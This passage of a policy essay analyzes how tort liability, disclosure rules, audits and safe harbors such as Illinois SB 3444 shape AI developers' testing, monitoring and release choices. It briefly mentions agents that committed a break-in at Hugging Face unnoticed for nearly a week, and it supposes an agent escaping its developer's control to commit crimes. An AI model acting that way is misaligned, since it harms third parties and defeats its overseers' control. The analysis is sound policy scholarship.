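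This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons across industries or states, but it concerns a reduction in liability. It shows that existing subsidiaries took less care once their parents had less to lose, not whether companies create subsidiaries when liability rises. The outcome measured is also pounds of pollution, which may not track injuries or cleanup costs. Pollution rose only modestly even though the parents might otherwise have faced multimillion-dollar bills, so regulation, reputation and the subsidiaries' own assets probably still restrained most plants.

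### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

Texas tried to solve the same problem by making oil and gas companies guarantee the cleanup money in advance. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't pollute groundwater or leak gas, but many small operators went out of business and left their wells unplugged. In 2001 the state decided to require a bond from every operator, who could either deposit the money or pay an insurer to guarantee it.

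Each operator had to comply with the rule when it renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the company had first applied, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare similar companies that came under the rule at different times. About 6% of producers left the industry immediately, on top of the roughly 10% that would normally leave in a year.

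Most of the companies that left were small. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* follows companies that were already producing before 1997 and divides them by size. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. The smaller 80% of companies also cut production by about 5% on average. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

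Harm fell as well. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by companies leaving the industry dropped from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51%.

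These environmental results rest mainly on comparisons before and after the rule, so they are less certain than the results on which firms left. But Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) also notes that violations by large drillers hardly changed, so a general improvement in the industry is an unlikely explanation. One owner may have several licenses, which could have distorted the count, but Boomhower got similar results after treating related companies as one.

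The bonds cost producers more than the expected claims, because insurers also charge for paperwork and uncertainty. A company that deposits cash instead cannot use it for anything else. Some of the producers that left may have been careful but unable to afford a bond.

#### Old wells, new owners

Boomhower's later work shows that the remedy was incomplete. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. They found that wells often change hands, especially once they earn little, and that low-revenue wells tend to go to companies with less revenue. A small company may run an old well more cheaply, but the seller also gets rid of a plugging bill of $20,000 to $180,000, which the buyer may never pay.

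According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of the study, idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Wells that passed from large firms to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large firms kept. Transferred wells produced about as much in total as other wells, so society gained little output from the transfers. This evidence is weaker than the Texas experiment because companies may choose to sell the wells that are hardest to plug.

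Financial requirements are often too low to persuade companies to plug their wells, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* puts the cost of plugging and cleaning up the country's wells at $151.3 billion if companies leave the job to governments. Still, the transfer of wells to small companies looks more like a case of liability deterring too little than of liability making behavior worse, because large companies would also have little reason to plug wells if they had no duty to do so.

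### Did heavier liability increase total harm?

None of the studies shows the full perverse effect, in which heavier liability leads firms to shift risk and total harm rises as a result.

| Study | What changed | Did risk move to companies less able to pay? | What happened to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringleb and Wiggins | Liability for long-delayed hazards rose | Probably, through new small companies | They did not measure it |
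| Brooks | Liability for oil spills rose | Mostly not, though some large companies used new subsidiaries | It fell, partly for other reasons |
| Alberini and Austin | Some states adopted strict liability | Possibly | It fell overall, but small firms did worse |
| Akey and Appel | Parents' liability fell | They studied existing subsidiaries | Pollution rose by 5% to 9% |
| Boomhower | Texas required bonds | No, production moved to larger companies | It fell sharply |
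| Armitage and colleagues | Wells changed owners | Yes | Owners plugged fewer wells |

Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause take less care, and they take more when they are required to have money available. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence that stronger liability shifts risk to such companies. Whether liability shifts risk this way seems to depend on how easily a large company can give up the dangerous work, and on whether victims or regulators can still hold it responsible afterward.

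### Would AI developers respond in the same way?

A factory can buy a hazardous part from a small supplier, but a leading AI lab cannot hire a small company to train its best model. Training requires a large shared investment in chips and researchers, and a lab that let an independent company release the model would be handing over its most valuable product. The oil companies Brooks studied are the closest comparison because they also had famous names and long futures to protect. The comparison is only partial, though, because some states made the owner of the oil pay for a carrier's spill, and AI developers face no such statute. If leading labs don't hand their best models to independent companies, the sales they would lose will probably be a bigger reason than liability.

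A subsidiary under the lab's control is different because the lab keeps the profits. *Bestfoods* is the best guide here. It suggests that a subsidiary would spend less on safety if courts made it harder to hold its parent liable, especially if the subsidiary were short of money. The direction of this effect should carry over to AI better than its size, because a plant can pollute 5% more, but a developer either publishes a model's weights or keeps them private.

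Old AI models resemble old oil and gas wells in that they earn little, can still cause harm, and might be taken over by a small company to serve the remaining customers. A lab has less need to find a buyer than a well's owner does, because deleting a model costs almost nothing while plugging a well is expensive. But selling a model could have worse consequences than selling a well, because if the small company publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them.

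Small firms matter most for modified models. A tiny company can offer an open model with its safeguards removed at a small fraction of the cost of training one. It has little to lose under any liability rule and could close before anyone traced an attack to its model, much like the short-lived companies that Ringleb and Wiggins had in mind. If liability made established companies refuse risky customers, small firms could serve them instead, without any large developer planning it.

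Suppose strict liability reduced the harm from leading developers by 20%. If they accounted for 90% of all expected harm, the harm from small firms would have to nearly triple to cancel the gain. If they accounted for half, a 20% increase in harm from small firms would cancel it. Alberini and Austin's finding that toxic releases fell overall is reassuring about AI only if most of the danger comes from the leading models. They also studied releases from physical sites, which investigators can inspect, so their results probably overstate what strict liability could do about open models.

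The Texas remedy would work best for companies that sell access to modified models. Texas could refuse to renew an operator's license, and it knew roughly what plugging a well would cost. A government could similarly require a bond before a company offered a model commercially, although nobody can estimate the cost of an AI disaster as precisely. Foreign labs and anonymous programmers who upload modified weights need no license.

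Wells often pass to smaller companies once they earn little, so a bond should do the most good if the operator has to provide it while the well still earns enough to cover the cost. Similarly, an AI developer could set money aside when it launches a model, and the fund could transfer with the model to any company that later takes it over.

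## Does the threat of lawsuits discourage testing and disclosure?

A developer can also lower its expected liability by learning less about its model. A safety test may reveal a flaw in time to fix it, but the results can become evidence in court. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits can usually demand relevant internal documents before trial, including test reports and emails about them. Whether liability encourages testing depends largely on how courts treat a developer that knew about a danger compared with one that never looked.

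### What a test is worth under each rule

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A $1 million test can show whether the flaw is there, and the developer can fix it for $3 million, but only after the test has located it. Testing the model and fixing any flaw it finds costs $1.3 million on average, while releasing the model untested causes $10 million of expected harm. The test therefore saves society $8.7 million on average.

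*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyzes when injurers will pay for this kind of knowledge. Under strict liability, a developer owes the same damages whether or not it knew about the flaw, so it compares $1.3 million with $10 million, as society would, and runs the test.

Under negligence, whether the threat of lawsuits discourages testing depends on what courts expect a developer to know. If courts judge only whether the developer acted reasonably given what it knew, a developer that skipped the test owes nothing, because nobody can fix a flaw they have not found. Testing would cost it $1.3 million and save it nothing. If courts instead treat skipping a worthwhile test as careless in itself, skipping it costs the developer $10 million on average.

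| Rule | Developer's cost without the test | Developer's cost with the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $1 million, with no reason to fix the flaw | No |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $1.3 million | Yes |
| Negligence, judged only on what it knew | $0 | $1.3 million | No |
| Negligence, if skipping the test is careless | $10 million | $1.3 million | Yes |

Courts can also expect companies to know too much. Shavell found that companies test excessively if courts hold them to the standard of a fully informed company even when the information was not worth its price. Suppose the test costs $6 million and the fix works only half the time. Testing and fixing would cost $6.3 million on average and leave $5 million of expected harm. The total of $11.3 million is worse for society than the $10 million of expected harm without testing. But a developer would still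 test and fix the model, because it would then owe nothing for the remaining harm and would avoid a $10 million liability by spending $6.3 million.

American courts generally ask what a company knew or should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products, more thoroughly when the danger was greater. A developer therefore cannot defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it was unaware of a flaw. But the plaintiff still has to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have run a test that would have revealed the flaw. With the $1 million test and the reliable fix, testing is worth its cost to the developer if juries would be persuaded more than 13% of the time.

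*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that an insured company that dislikes uncertainty may prefer not to learn about its risks, even under strict liability. Suppose a test costs $1 million, the fix works half the time, and an insurer charges $10 million to cover an untested model. If the developer tests, it has a 90% chance of paying only the $1 million for the test and a 10% chance of paying $54 million, which includes the $50 million an insurer would charge if it knew about the flaw. Testing costs $6.3 million on average, less than the $10 million for insuring an untested model, but a startup that could not survive a $54 million bill might still skip the test and pay the certain $10 million.

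Insurers can design policies that don't discourage customers from looking for dangers. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe one in which every customer pays the same premium, and those who investigate, find a serious danger and pay for extra precautions receive a rebate. The insurer must be able to see what precautions each customer took, which is harder with AI safety measures than with a sprinkler system.

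### When knowing about a flaw raises the damages

Ordinary damages under strict liability do not increase because the developer knew about a risk, but punitive damages may. Return to the $1 million test and the fix that works half the time. Suppose the developer releases the model even if the test finds the flaw, and juries triple the damages for a known risk. The developer's average cost if it tests is then

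$1 million + 10% × ($3 million + 50% × $300 million) = $16.3 million

Not testing costs the developer $10 million, so even strict liability discourages the test, although testing would reduce the total cost to society from $10 million to $6.3 million. In this example, damages need to rise only to about 1.7 times their original level, rather than triple, before they discourage testing.

The developer might respond to a bad result by withholding the model, as punitive damages should encourage it to do. It would then lose the profit from the release rather than pay the damages. If the model is worth less than $90 million to the developer, the developer is better off testing it and withholding it if the test finds the flaw. If the model is worth more than that, the developer is better off not testing. Penalties for known risks are therefore most likely to discourage testing of the most profitable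 models.

So far this is weak deterrence, because the developer would not have tested without liability either. Liability makes things worse if the developer had its own reasons to test. Suppose testing and fixing would earn it an extra $3 million because customers prefer reliable models. Without liability, it would spend the $1.3 million to test and fix the model. With strict liability and tripled damages, testing adds $6.3 million to its costs, more than twice the extra earnings, so the developer does not test. Average harm then rises from $5 million to $10 million.

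A negligence rule that considers only what the developer knew can also discourage testing, even without punitive awards. If juries always found it careless to release a model after an unreliable fix, testing would cost the developer $6.3 million on average, while not testing would cost nothing.

### Toxic products that nobody tested

The best-known account of companies choosing ignorance concerns chemicals. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market, and blamed this partly on how courts handle causation. Someone who develops cancer decades after using a product must produce scientific evidence that the product caused it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research. Without it, victims usually cannot prove their case, but if the manufacturer does the research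 and finds a danger, it may give their lawyers the evidence they lack. Wagner adds that courts do not reliably protect even manufacturers with exemplary testing programs.

This problem arises under strict liability too, because victims still have to prove causation. Suppose they could do so only 5% of the time when nobody had tested the product. Not testing would then cost the company in the first example $0.5 million, less than the $1.3 million for testing and fixing. Even a duty to test has little effect if victims cannot show that the untested product hurt them. In later work, Wagner called the result an "ignorance equilibrium."

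Scientists cannot obtain some of the missing knowledge. Wagner cites a calculation that it would take six million rodents, half of them unexposed, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Other knowledge is missing only because nobody paid for an ordinary study. Wagner criticizes courts for making victims bear both kinds of uncertainty. The same distinction applies to AI, since no test can rule out every unexpected behavior in a complex model, but a company can study whether its chatbot tends to agree with delusional users.

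The 80% figure, which dates from the 1990s, is consistent with Wagner's explanation but does not show how much liability reduced testing. Wagner also blames markets and weak regulation. Companies have less reason to pay for research when competitors selling the same chemical can use the results, and some chemicals probably went untested because they seemed too harmless to study.

Wagner also limits the argument mainly to illnesses that take years to appear and have many possible causes. Courts can much more easily link a product to an immediate injury or to a rare disease with one known cause. Most current chatbot suits resemble these easier cases in that a transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but a jury must still decide whether those messages caused a suicide. A gradual effect, such as heavy users becoming more isolated over several years, would be closer to a toxic exposure. Proving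 it might require comparing the records of many thousands of users, which the developer holds.

### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Requiring companies to publish what they learn about their products' dangers may stop them from hiding those dangers, but it also makes them less inclined to investigate. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model companies that can pay to discover how dangerous their products are, initially assuming that the companies aren't liable for harm.

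In a simplified example, half of all chatbots are safe. A developer earns $20 million from a chatbot it has shown to be safe, $2 million from one it has admitted is dangerous, and $10 million from one that customers know nobody has tested. If the law requires disclosure, testing brings in $11 million on average, only $1 million more than not testing.

If disclosure is voluntary, the developer can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers become suspicious of silence, so a silent developer might earn $8 million rather than $10 million. But they do not assume the worst, because some silent developers never tested. Testing now brings in $14 million on average, $6 million more than not testing. A developer that can test for $3 million will do so if disclosure is voluntary but not if it is compulsory.

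Polinsky and Shavell show that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives customers all the information that companies have, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to gather more information but hide the bad news. The same is true under negligence, because companies in the model take reasonable care and therefore owe nothing. Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effects. Customers receive full compensation for any harm, so they have no reason to care about the risk, and the company sets its price based on what it has learned.

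This model leaves out the main benefit of a safety test, which is the chance to fix the problems it reveals, so the model's result is less alarming for AI than it first appears. Companies in the model choose their precautions before they learn the size of the risk, so a bad test result can change prices and sales but cannot lead to a repair. If a developer expects to pay for harm and can fix what it finds, it has a further reason to test, whatever the disclosure rule.

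In other ways, the model makes strict liability look better than it is. It assumes that victims are customers who always recover their losses, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may be strangers who need the developer's test results to connect the attack to its AI system. A rule that makes the developer publish those results raises its chance of having to pay, so even a strictly liable developer might avoid a test it expected to go badly.

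Disclosure can also help users protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell find that if users can reduce the danger, a strictly liable company has a reason to reveal even bad results, provided it does not have to compensate users who were careless. A developer might, for example, warn businesses not to give a certain agent access to their payment systems. Such a warning would not help a stranger who has no relationship with those businesses.

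SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, so the developer cannot easily respond to disclosure duties by stopping risk assessments altogether. It has more freedom over how deeply it investigates each risk.

### What lawyers keep out of cybersecurity reports

Cybersecurity offers more direct evidence of how fear of lawsuits affects technical investigations. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers and specialists in security, risk and insurance about how companies prepare for and respond to cyberattacks. Companies increasingly put lawyers in charge of the response, partly because attorney-client privilege and a related protection for material prepared for litigation can keep an investigation confidential.

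According to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers told researchers that even before a cyberattack, they tried to prevent risk assessments from showing glaring weaknesses, such as items marked in red. After an attack, they limited what investigators wrote down and sometimes told them not to produce a final report, which could leave the company's own engineers without a full account of what had gone wrong. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) quotes the study's conclusion that these lawyers "frequently undermine the long-term cybersecurity of their clients and society more broadly."

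Court decisions help explain the lawyers' caution. In January 2021 a federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled that neither protection covered forensic reports on a security incident, because the company would have commissioned them in the ordinary course of business. Baker McKenzie's *Protecting privilege over forensic incident reports in data breach cases* (2021) describes the ruling as part of a trend. Courts are likely to let plaintiffs read reports that engineers need for routine repairs, which gives lawyers a reason to keep such reports short or prevent them from being written.

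These interviews are good evidence that the legal risk changes what companies write down. They are weaker evidence about security, because Schwarcz and colleagues did not compare breaches at companies with and without such lawyers. In an earlier article, *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine* (2022), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods wrote that it was not entirely clear how much concern for confidentiality altered investigations. Some companies may investigate as thoroughly as before but discuss the results aloud rather than in writing.

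A similar practice at an AI developer would be hard for outsiders to detect, because the company could still run all its usual tests. But its lawyers might ask researchers to describe a dangerous result as a "limitation," or to present it in a meeting rather than a memo. The staff deciding on the release six months later would then have less information about the danger.

### Do companies audit more if the results are secret?

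If companies avoid examining themselves for fear that the findings will be used against them, lawmakers could keep those findings out of court. Many American states tried this in the 1990s for environmental audits, in which a company checks whether its own plants obey pollution rules. Some gave companies a self-audit privilege, which keeps the audit report confidential. Some gave them immunity from penalties for violations they found, reported and corrected. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed the privilege but reduced its own penalties for companies that reported their violations.

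Research on these policies suggests that inspections matter at least as much as secrecy. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that conducted audits said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report their own violations to the federal agency if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed.

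Neither result isolates the effect of keeping an audit report secret, and the number of violations a company discloses does not measure how hard it looked for them. But the pattern fits the testing example. A company that fears an inspection expects someone else to find the problem, so it gains less by staying ignorant. AI developers face few such inspections, so a privilege that keeps audit reports secret would, on its own, be a poor substitute for them. It would also deprive injured people of evidence, including evidence that a company had found a danger and ignored it.

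American evidence law already has a narrower protection. If a company makes a product safer after an accident, plaintiffs in federal court generally cannot use the improvement to prove that the earlier version was defective or that the company was careless. Most courts do not extend this rule to the investigation that led to the improvement. If a developer retrains a chatbot after a suicide, plaintiffs generally cannot use the new version to prove fault, but the jury may still see the developer's internal report on the old one.

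### Is safety testing a shield or a weapon?

In *Raine*, OpenAI is citing its testing before release in its defense, while the plaintiffs allege that it cut that testing short to launch sooner. Both arguments give developers a reason to test, because a company that had done no testing would lack that defense and face a stronger accusation.

Plaintiffs can also use a company's internal research against it, as happened in *Garcia* with Google's research on the dangers of its own chatbot. A company that had supplied the same chips but never studied the technology would have been harder to sue for knowingly helping Character.AI. Google would probably also have been in a better position if it had studied the dangers and then kept away from the startup, so the ruling penalized both Google's knowledge and what it allegedly did with it.

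Which effect is stronger depends on whether other developers run the same test. Consider the $1 million test and the unreliable fix again, this time under negligence. If competitors all run the test, juries might find a developer that skipped it careless 70% of the time, giving skipping an expected cost of $7 million. Testing has an expected cost of at most $6.3 million, even if juries always hold the result against the developer, so liability encourages the test.

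If no other developer runs the test, juries might find it careless to skip it only 10% of the time. Not testing then costs $1 million, while testing costs at least $1.3 million. A developer therefore has little legal reason to be the first to look for a new kind of danger, and its researchers' emails about what they found could be very damaging. The threat of lawsuits is least likely to discourage standard tests of whether a model helps with weapons or self-harm. It is most likely to discourage research into harms that no one has yet measured, which would eventually produce the next standard tests.

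#### Monitoring records as evidence of knowledge

Monitoring continues after release, so it produces far more evidence about particular people than testing does. The *Raine* complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of a teenager's messages for self-harm content, but the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. The plaintiffs use the flags to argue that OpenAI could see the danger as it developed.

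The issue is even clearer in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected troubling activity on the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and banned it. The company considered telling the police but decided that the activity did not indicate an imminent threat. Victims' families argue that OpenAI knew enough to warn the authorities. In the Florida State University case, by contrast, OpenAI can answer that it had no way of knowing what the shooter planned.

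A developer comparing the two cases might conclude that it is legally safer to notice less. It could send fewer flagged conversations to human reviewers, delete records sooner, or publish the model's weights instead of hosting it, which would leave it with no logs of how people use the model. Each choice would also reduce its ability to stop a dangerous user, so the threat of lawsuits could end up reducing safety.

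Whether courts reward such a choice depends on whether they hold a company responsible only for what it knew or also for what it should have found out, a distinction Shavell drew. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect a potential victim if the therapist has determined, or under professional standards should have determined, that a patient is seriously dangerous. A developer would gain a good deal from ignoring warning signs if judges required actual knowledge, but less if they applied the *Tarasoff* test to chatbots and competitors' systems routinely caught those signs.

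OpenAI first responded to Tumbler Ridge in the safer direction, telling the Canadian government that it had broadened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. Public outrage and political pressure may explain this better than liability does, because a lawsuit over one missed warning gives a company reason to report more but also reason to look for fewer warning signs. More reporting could also send police many false alarms, and people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot if they expected a visit from an officer.

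The Hugging Face break-in shows that ignorance can expose a developer to legal risk. If OpenAI really took nearly a week to notice what its agents had done, a plaintiff could argue that it monitored them carelessly. A developer running powerful agents on its own servers will find it hard to persuade a jury that it had no reason to watch them.

### Penalties for failing to investigate

Penalizing deliberate ignorance as heavily as knowledge would remove its advantage. In the example with tripled damages, testing cost the developer $16.3 million and not testing cost $10 million. If juries also tripled the damages when a developer had deliberately avoided a reasonable test, not testing would cost $30 million, so the developer would test. It could still release a dangerous model, but it could not escape the higher damages by skipping the test.

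Courts could instead presume that a product caused an injury if its maker skipped a test that would have helped show whether it did. The maker could rebut the presumption with its own evidence. This deals directly with Wagner's problem. If the presumption let victims of an untested product recover half the time instead of 5% of the time, skipping the test in the first example would cost the maker $5 million instead of $0.5 million, and the $1.3 million test would be worthwhile. But some companies would pay for injuries their products had not caused, and the presumption would not help a victim who does not know which model an attacker used.

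Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy." Wagner wants tort law to go beyond damages and make companies rigorously investigate widespread harms they may be causing, as well as disclose what they already know. A court could, for example, order a developer to pay for an independent study of how its companion chatbot affects teenagers. The study would produce information before thousands of separate victims had proved their cases, although a court would normally need a lawsuit of some kind before it could order one.

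All of these penalties require someone to decide which tests a developer should have run. For a general-purpose model, that list has no natural limit, and after a disaster, the test that would have revealed the flaw will seem obvious. Developers that feared this hindsight might spend heavily on tests of little value, like the $6 million test above. A sensible rule would depend on whether the test was known and affordable at the time, and whether there was already some sign of danger. That would protect developers from unreasonable demands but leave the first investigation of a new danger largely voluntary.

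A company can also obey a duty to investigate without learning much. It might test a chatbot only in short conversations when the danger appears after weeks of use, or stop testing as soon as it gets a reassuring result. Wagner's 2022 proposal covers companies that distort information as well as those that avoid it. But proving distortion would require access to records of the tests the company considered and rejected, and lawyers who limit written reports would have good reason to limit those records too.

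### Compulsory outside audits

Regulators can take away developers' choice of whether to test by requiring tests before a release and having outsiders check them. Polinsky and Shavell write that mandatory disclosure would be clearly desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, because disclosure could not then discourage testing. In practice, regulators know too little to do this. At the time of their article, American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic.

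AI audits would have the same limitation, and the gaps would change as models gained new abilities. An auditor could confirm that a developer had run every required test, but those tests might not cover the worst danger. Open-ended audits, such as a period in which outside researchers try to make the model misbehave, are better suited to finding unknown dangers but harder to enforce. Two competent teams may find different problems, and neither can certify that it has found them all.

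Existing rules do not include a general audit requirement. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required yearly audits by an independent third party to check compliance with the bill's safety requirements. SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, and the European code requires outside testing but allows exceptions.

The accuracy of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which already had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some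 of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they inspected reduced their pollution.

That is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect both the reports and the risk, because the plants did not choose which system they came under. The lesson about payment should apply to AI, where a testing company that disappoints a leading lab could lose one of its few possible customers. The rest of the result is less certain to carry over, because inspectors can measure a chimney's emissions twice and compare the numbers, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure many of the most important dangers. Few people can test a frontier model well, and some of them used to work for the companies they would audit.

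Compulsory tests would make it safer to keep heavy penalties for known risks, because developers could no longer avoid those penalties by staying ignorant. In the example with the unreliable fix, a developer that had to run the test and found the flaw would face $153 million in costs if it released the model, so it would withhold any model worth less than that. But fixing and releasing the flawed model would cost society only $53 million on average, so tripled damages would also lead developers to withhold some models whose benefits were greater than their harm.

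## Do safe harbors make developers safer or only harder to sue?

Lawmakers can offer developers a safe harbor, or legal protection, for running a test instead of penalizing them for skipping it. Recent bills and laws offer safe harbors to companies that publish safety documents, meet a recognized standard, pass an outside audit, or find and fix a problem. The effect of these safe harbors on safety depends mostly on how much care developers must take to qualify, compared with what they would have taken anyway.

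### Where the qualifying line falls

Suppose a model could cause $1 billion of harm, and its developer has ample assets and can choose among four levels of care.

| Level of care | Cost | Chance of the harm | Cost to society, including expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3% | $30 million |
| Basic | $2 million | 2% | $22 million |
| Good | $6 million | 1% | $16 million |
| Thorough | $10 million | 0.5% | $15 million |

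Thorough care is best for society, and a strictly liable developer will choose it if it always has to pay. If victims can trace the harm to the developer only 30% of the time, basic care becomes the developer's cheapest option, at $2 million plus 30% of $20 million, or $8 million.

The next table adds a safe harbor that removes all liability. It shows what developers choose if they can qualify by publishing documents that cost $0.5 million to prepare, by taking good care, or by taking thorough care.

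| Chance of having to pay | No safe harbor | Protection for publishing documents | Protection for good care | Protection for thorough care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 30% | Basic | None | Good | Basic |
| 60% | Good | None | Good | Thorough |
| 100% | Thorough | None | Good | Thorough |

A safe harbor for good care leads the developer with a 30% chance of having to pay to move up from basic to good care. But the developer that always has to pay drops from thorough to good care, which saves it $4 million and doubles the expected harm from $5 million to $10 million. The developer with a 10% chance of having to pay ignores the safe harbor, because qualifying costs $6 million and its expected liability is only $3 million.

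In this example, a safe harbor that requires thorough care never reduces care, but qualifying for it is too expensive to attract the developer that takes basic care. A safe harbor that requires only publishing documents leads every developer to take no care, because publishing them removes its liability whatever else it does.

Any of these safe harbors can also increase the number of risky releases. Without a safe harbor, a developer that always has to pay for harm releases only models worth more than $15 million to it. With a safe harbor for thorough care, it releases any model worth more than $10 million, and with one for documents, any model worth more than $0.5 million. A LawAI commentary on SB 1047 similarly argues that if developers in any field can pass their risks to other people, they will tend to produce innovations with less net value to society.

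A safe harbor that protects only developers who take thorough care works much like a negligence rule applied by courts that always know how much care is reasonable. Since negligence already applies to AI developers, such a safe harbor would mainly remove their uncertainty about what a jury will decide. Other proposals are more worrying because they require much less than reasonable care.

### What Illinois SB 3444 offered

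The clearest example is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. The bill would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms." It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing.

Under the bill, a critical harm was one that a frontier model caused or materially enabled, and that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a hacker directed a model to attack hospitals, the bill would not have protected the model's developer.

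To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model at release. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a merely careless developer would have kept its protection.

The protocol had to summarize the developer's testing, thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, security for unreleased weights and plans for monitoring deployed models. The bill set no minimum for any of these. The developer had to state "whether and how" it would use outside testers, so it could choose not to use any. A developer that broke its own protocol before release would have lost its protection, so *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) was slightly too harsh in reporting that the bill had no measure for enforcing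 the safety plan. But a developer would have kept its protection if it wrote an undemanding protocol, or if it abandoned its promises to monitor the model after release.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice. It could instead agree to let a federal agency evaluate its models and publish information about the released ones. It did not have to pass the evaluations, although releasing a model after a very bad result might have been reckless. Complying with another state's similar law would also have been enough, so a developer that already followed California's SB 53 could probably have gained immunity in Illinois at almost no extra cost and without becoming any safer.

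The damage threshold would have given developers an incentive to release the more destructive of two agents in some cases. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of escaping the developer's control and committing crimes, and one would cause $900 million of damage and the other $5 billion. If courts always made the developer pay for harm that the bill did not cover, expected liability would be $9 million for the less destructive agent and zero for the other. This incentive is worse than having no liability at all, which would have left the developer indifferent. But developers can rarely predict damage this precisely, so the loss of ordinary deterrence would have mattered more than this incentive.

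That loss could have changed how developers release models. In the earlier negligence example, expected liability is $0.8 million for hosted access and $3 million for open release, so a developer that would save $1 million by publishing the weights hosts the model instead. If SB 3444 covered the harm, both figures would drop to zero and the developer would publish, a less safe choice than under current law. Under strict liability with poor tracing, liability favors open release, and the safe harbor would remove that pressure too.

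The bill also left "release" undefined. A developer might have met the conditions when it launched a hosted model, then argued that it did not need to meet them again when it published the weights a year later. The bill waived its paperwork for a new model if the developer did not reasonably foresee that the model's abilities or risks would differ materially from those of one it had already evaluated. Publishing the weights leaves a model's abilities unchanged but can raise its risks, so a court might not have accepted the waiver in that case.

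### OpenAI's support and reversal

OpenAI backed SB 3444 in the spring of 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for OpenAI, warned against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules. Avoiding a patchwork is a reason for states to accept the same safety reports, but it does not explain why a developer that files them should owe nothing to the victims of a disaster.

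Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." That was an exaggeration, since developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. Weil was more exact, telling Munis that developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when its activities are highly dangerous. Courts have not yet classified AI as such an activity, but the bill's standard was far more lenient than even negligence.

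Two years earlier, Anthropic had argued that SB 1047 would encourage effective safety plans by tying companies' liability to them, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Under that approach, a plan helps a developer if it is good enough to count as reasonable care, whereas under SB 3444 a useless plan would have given the same protection as an excellent one.

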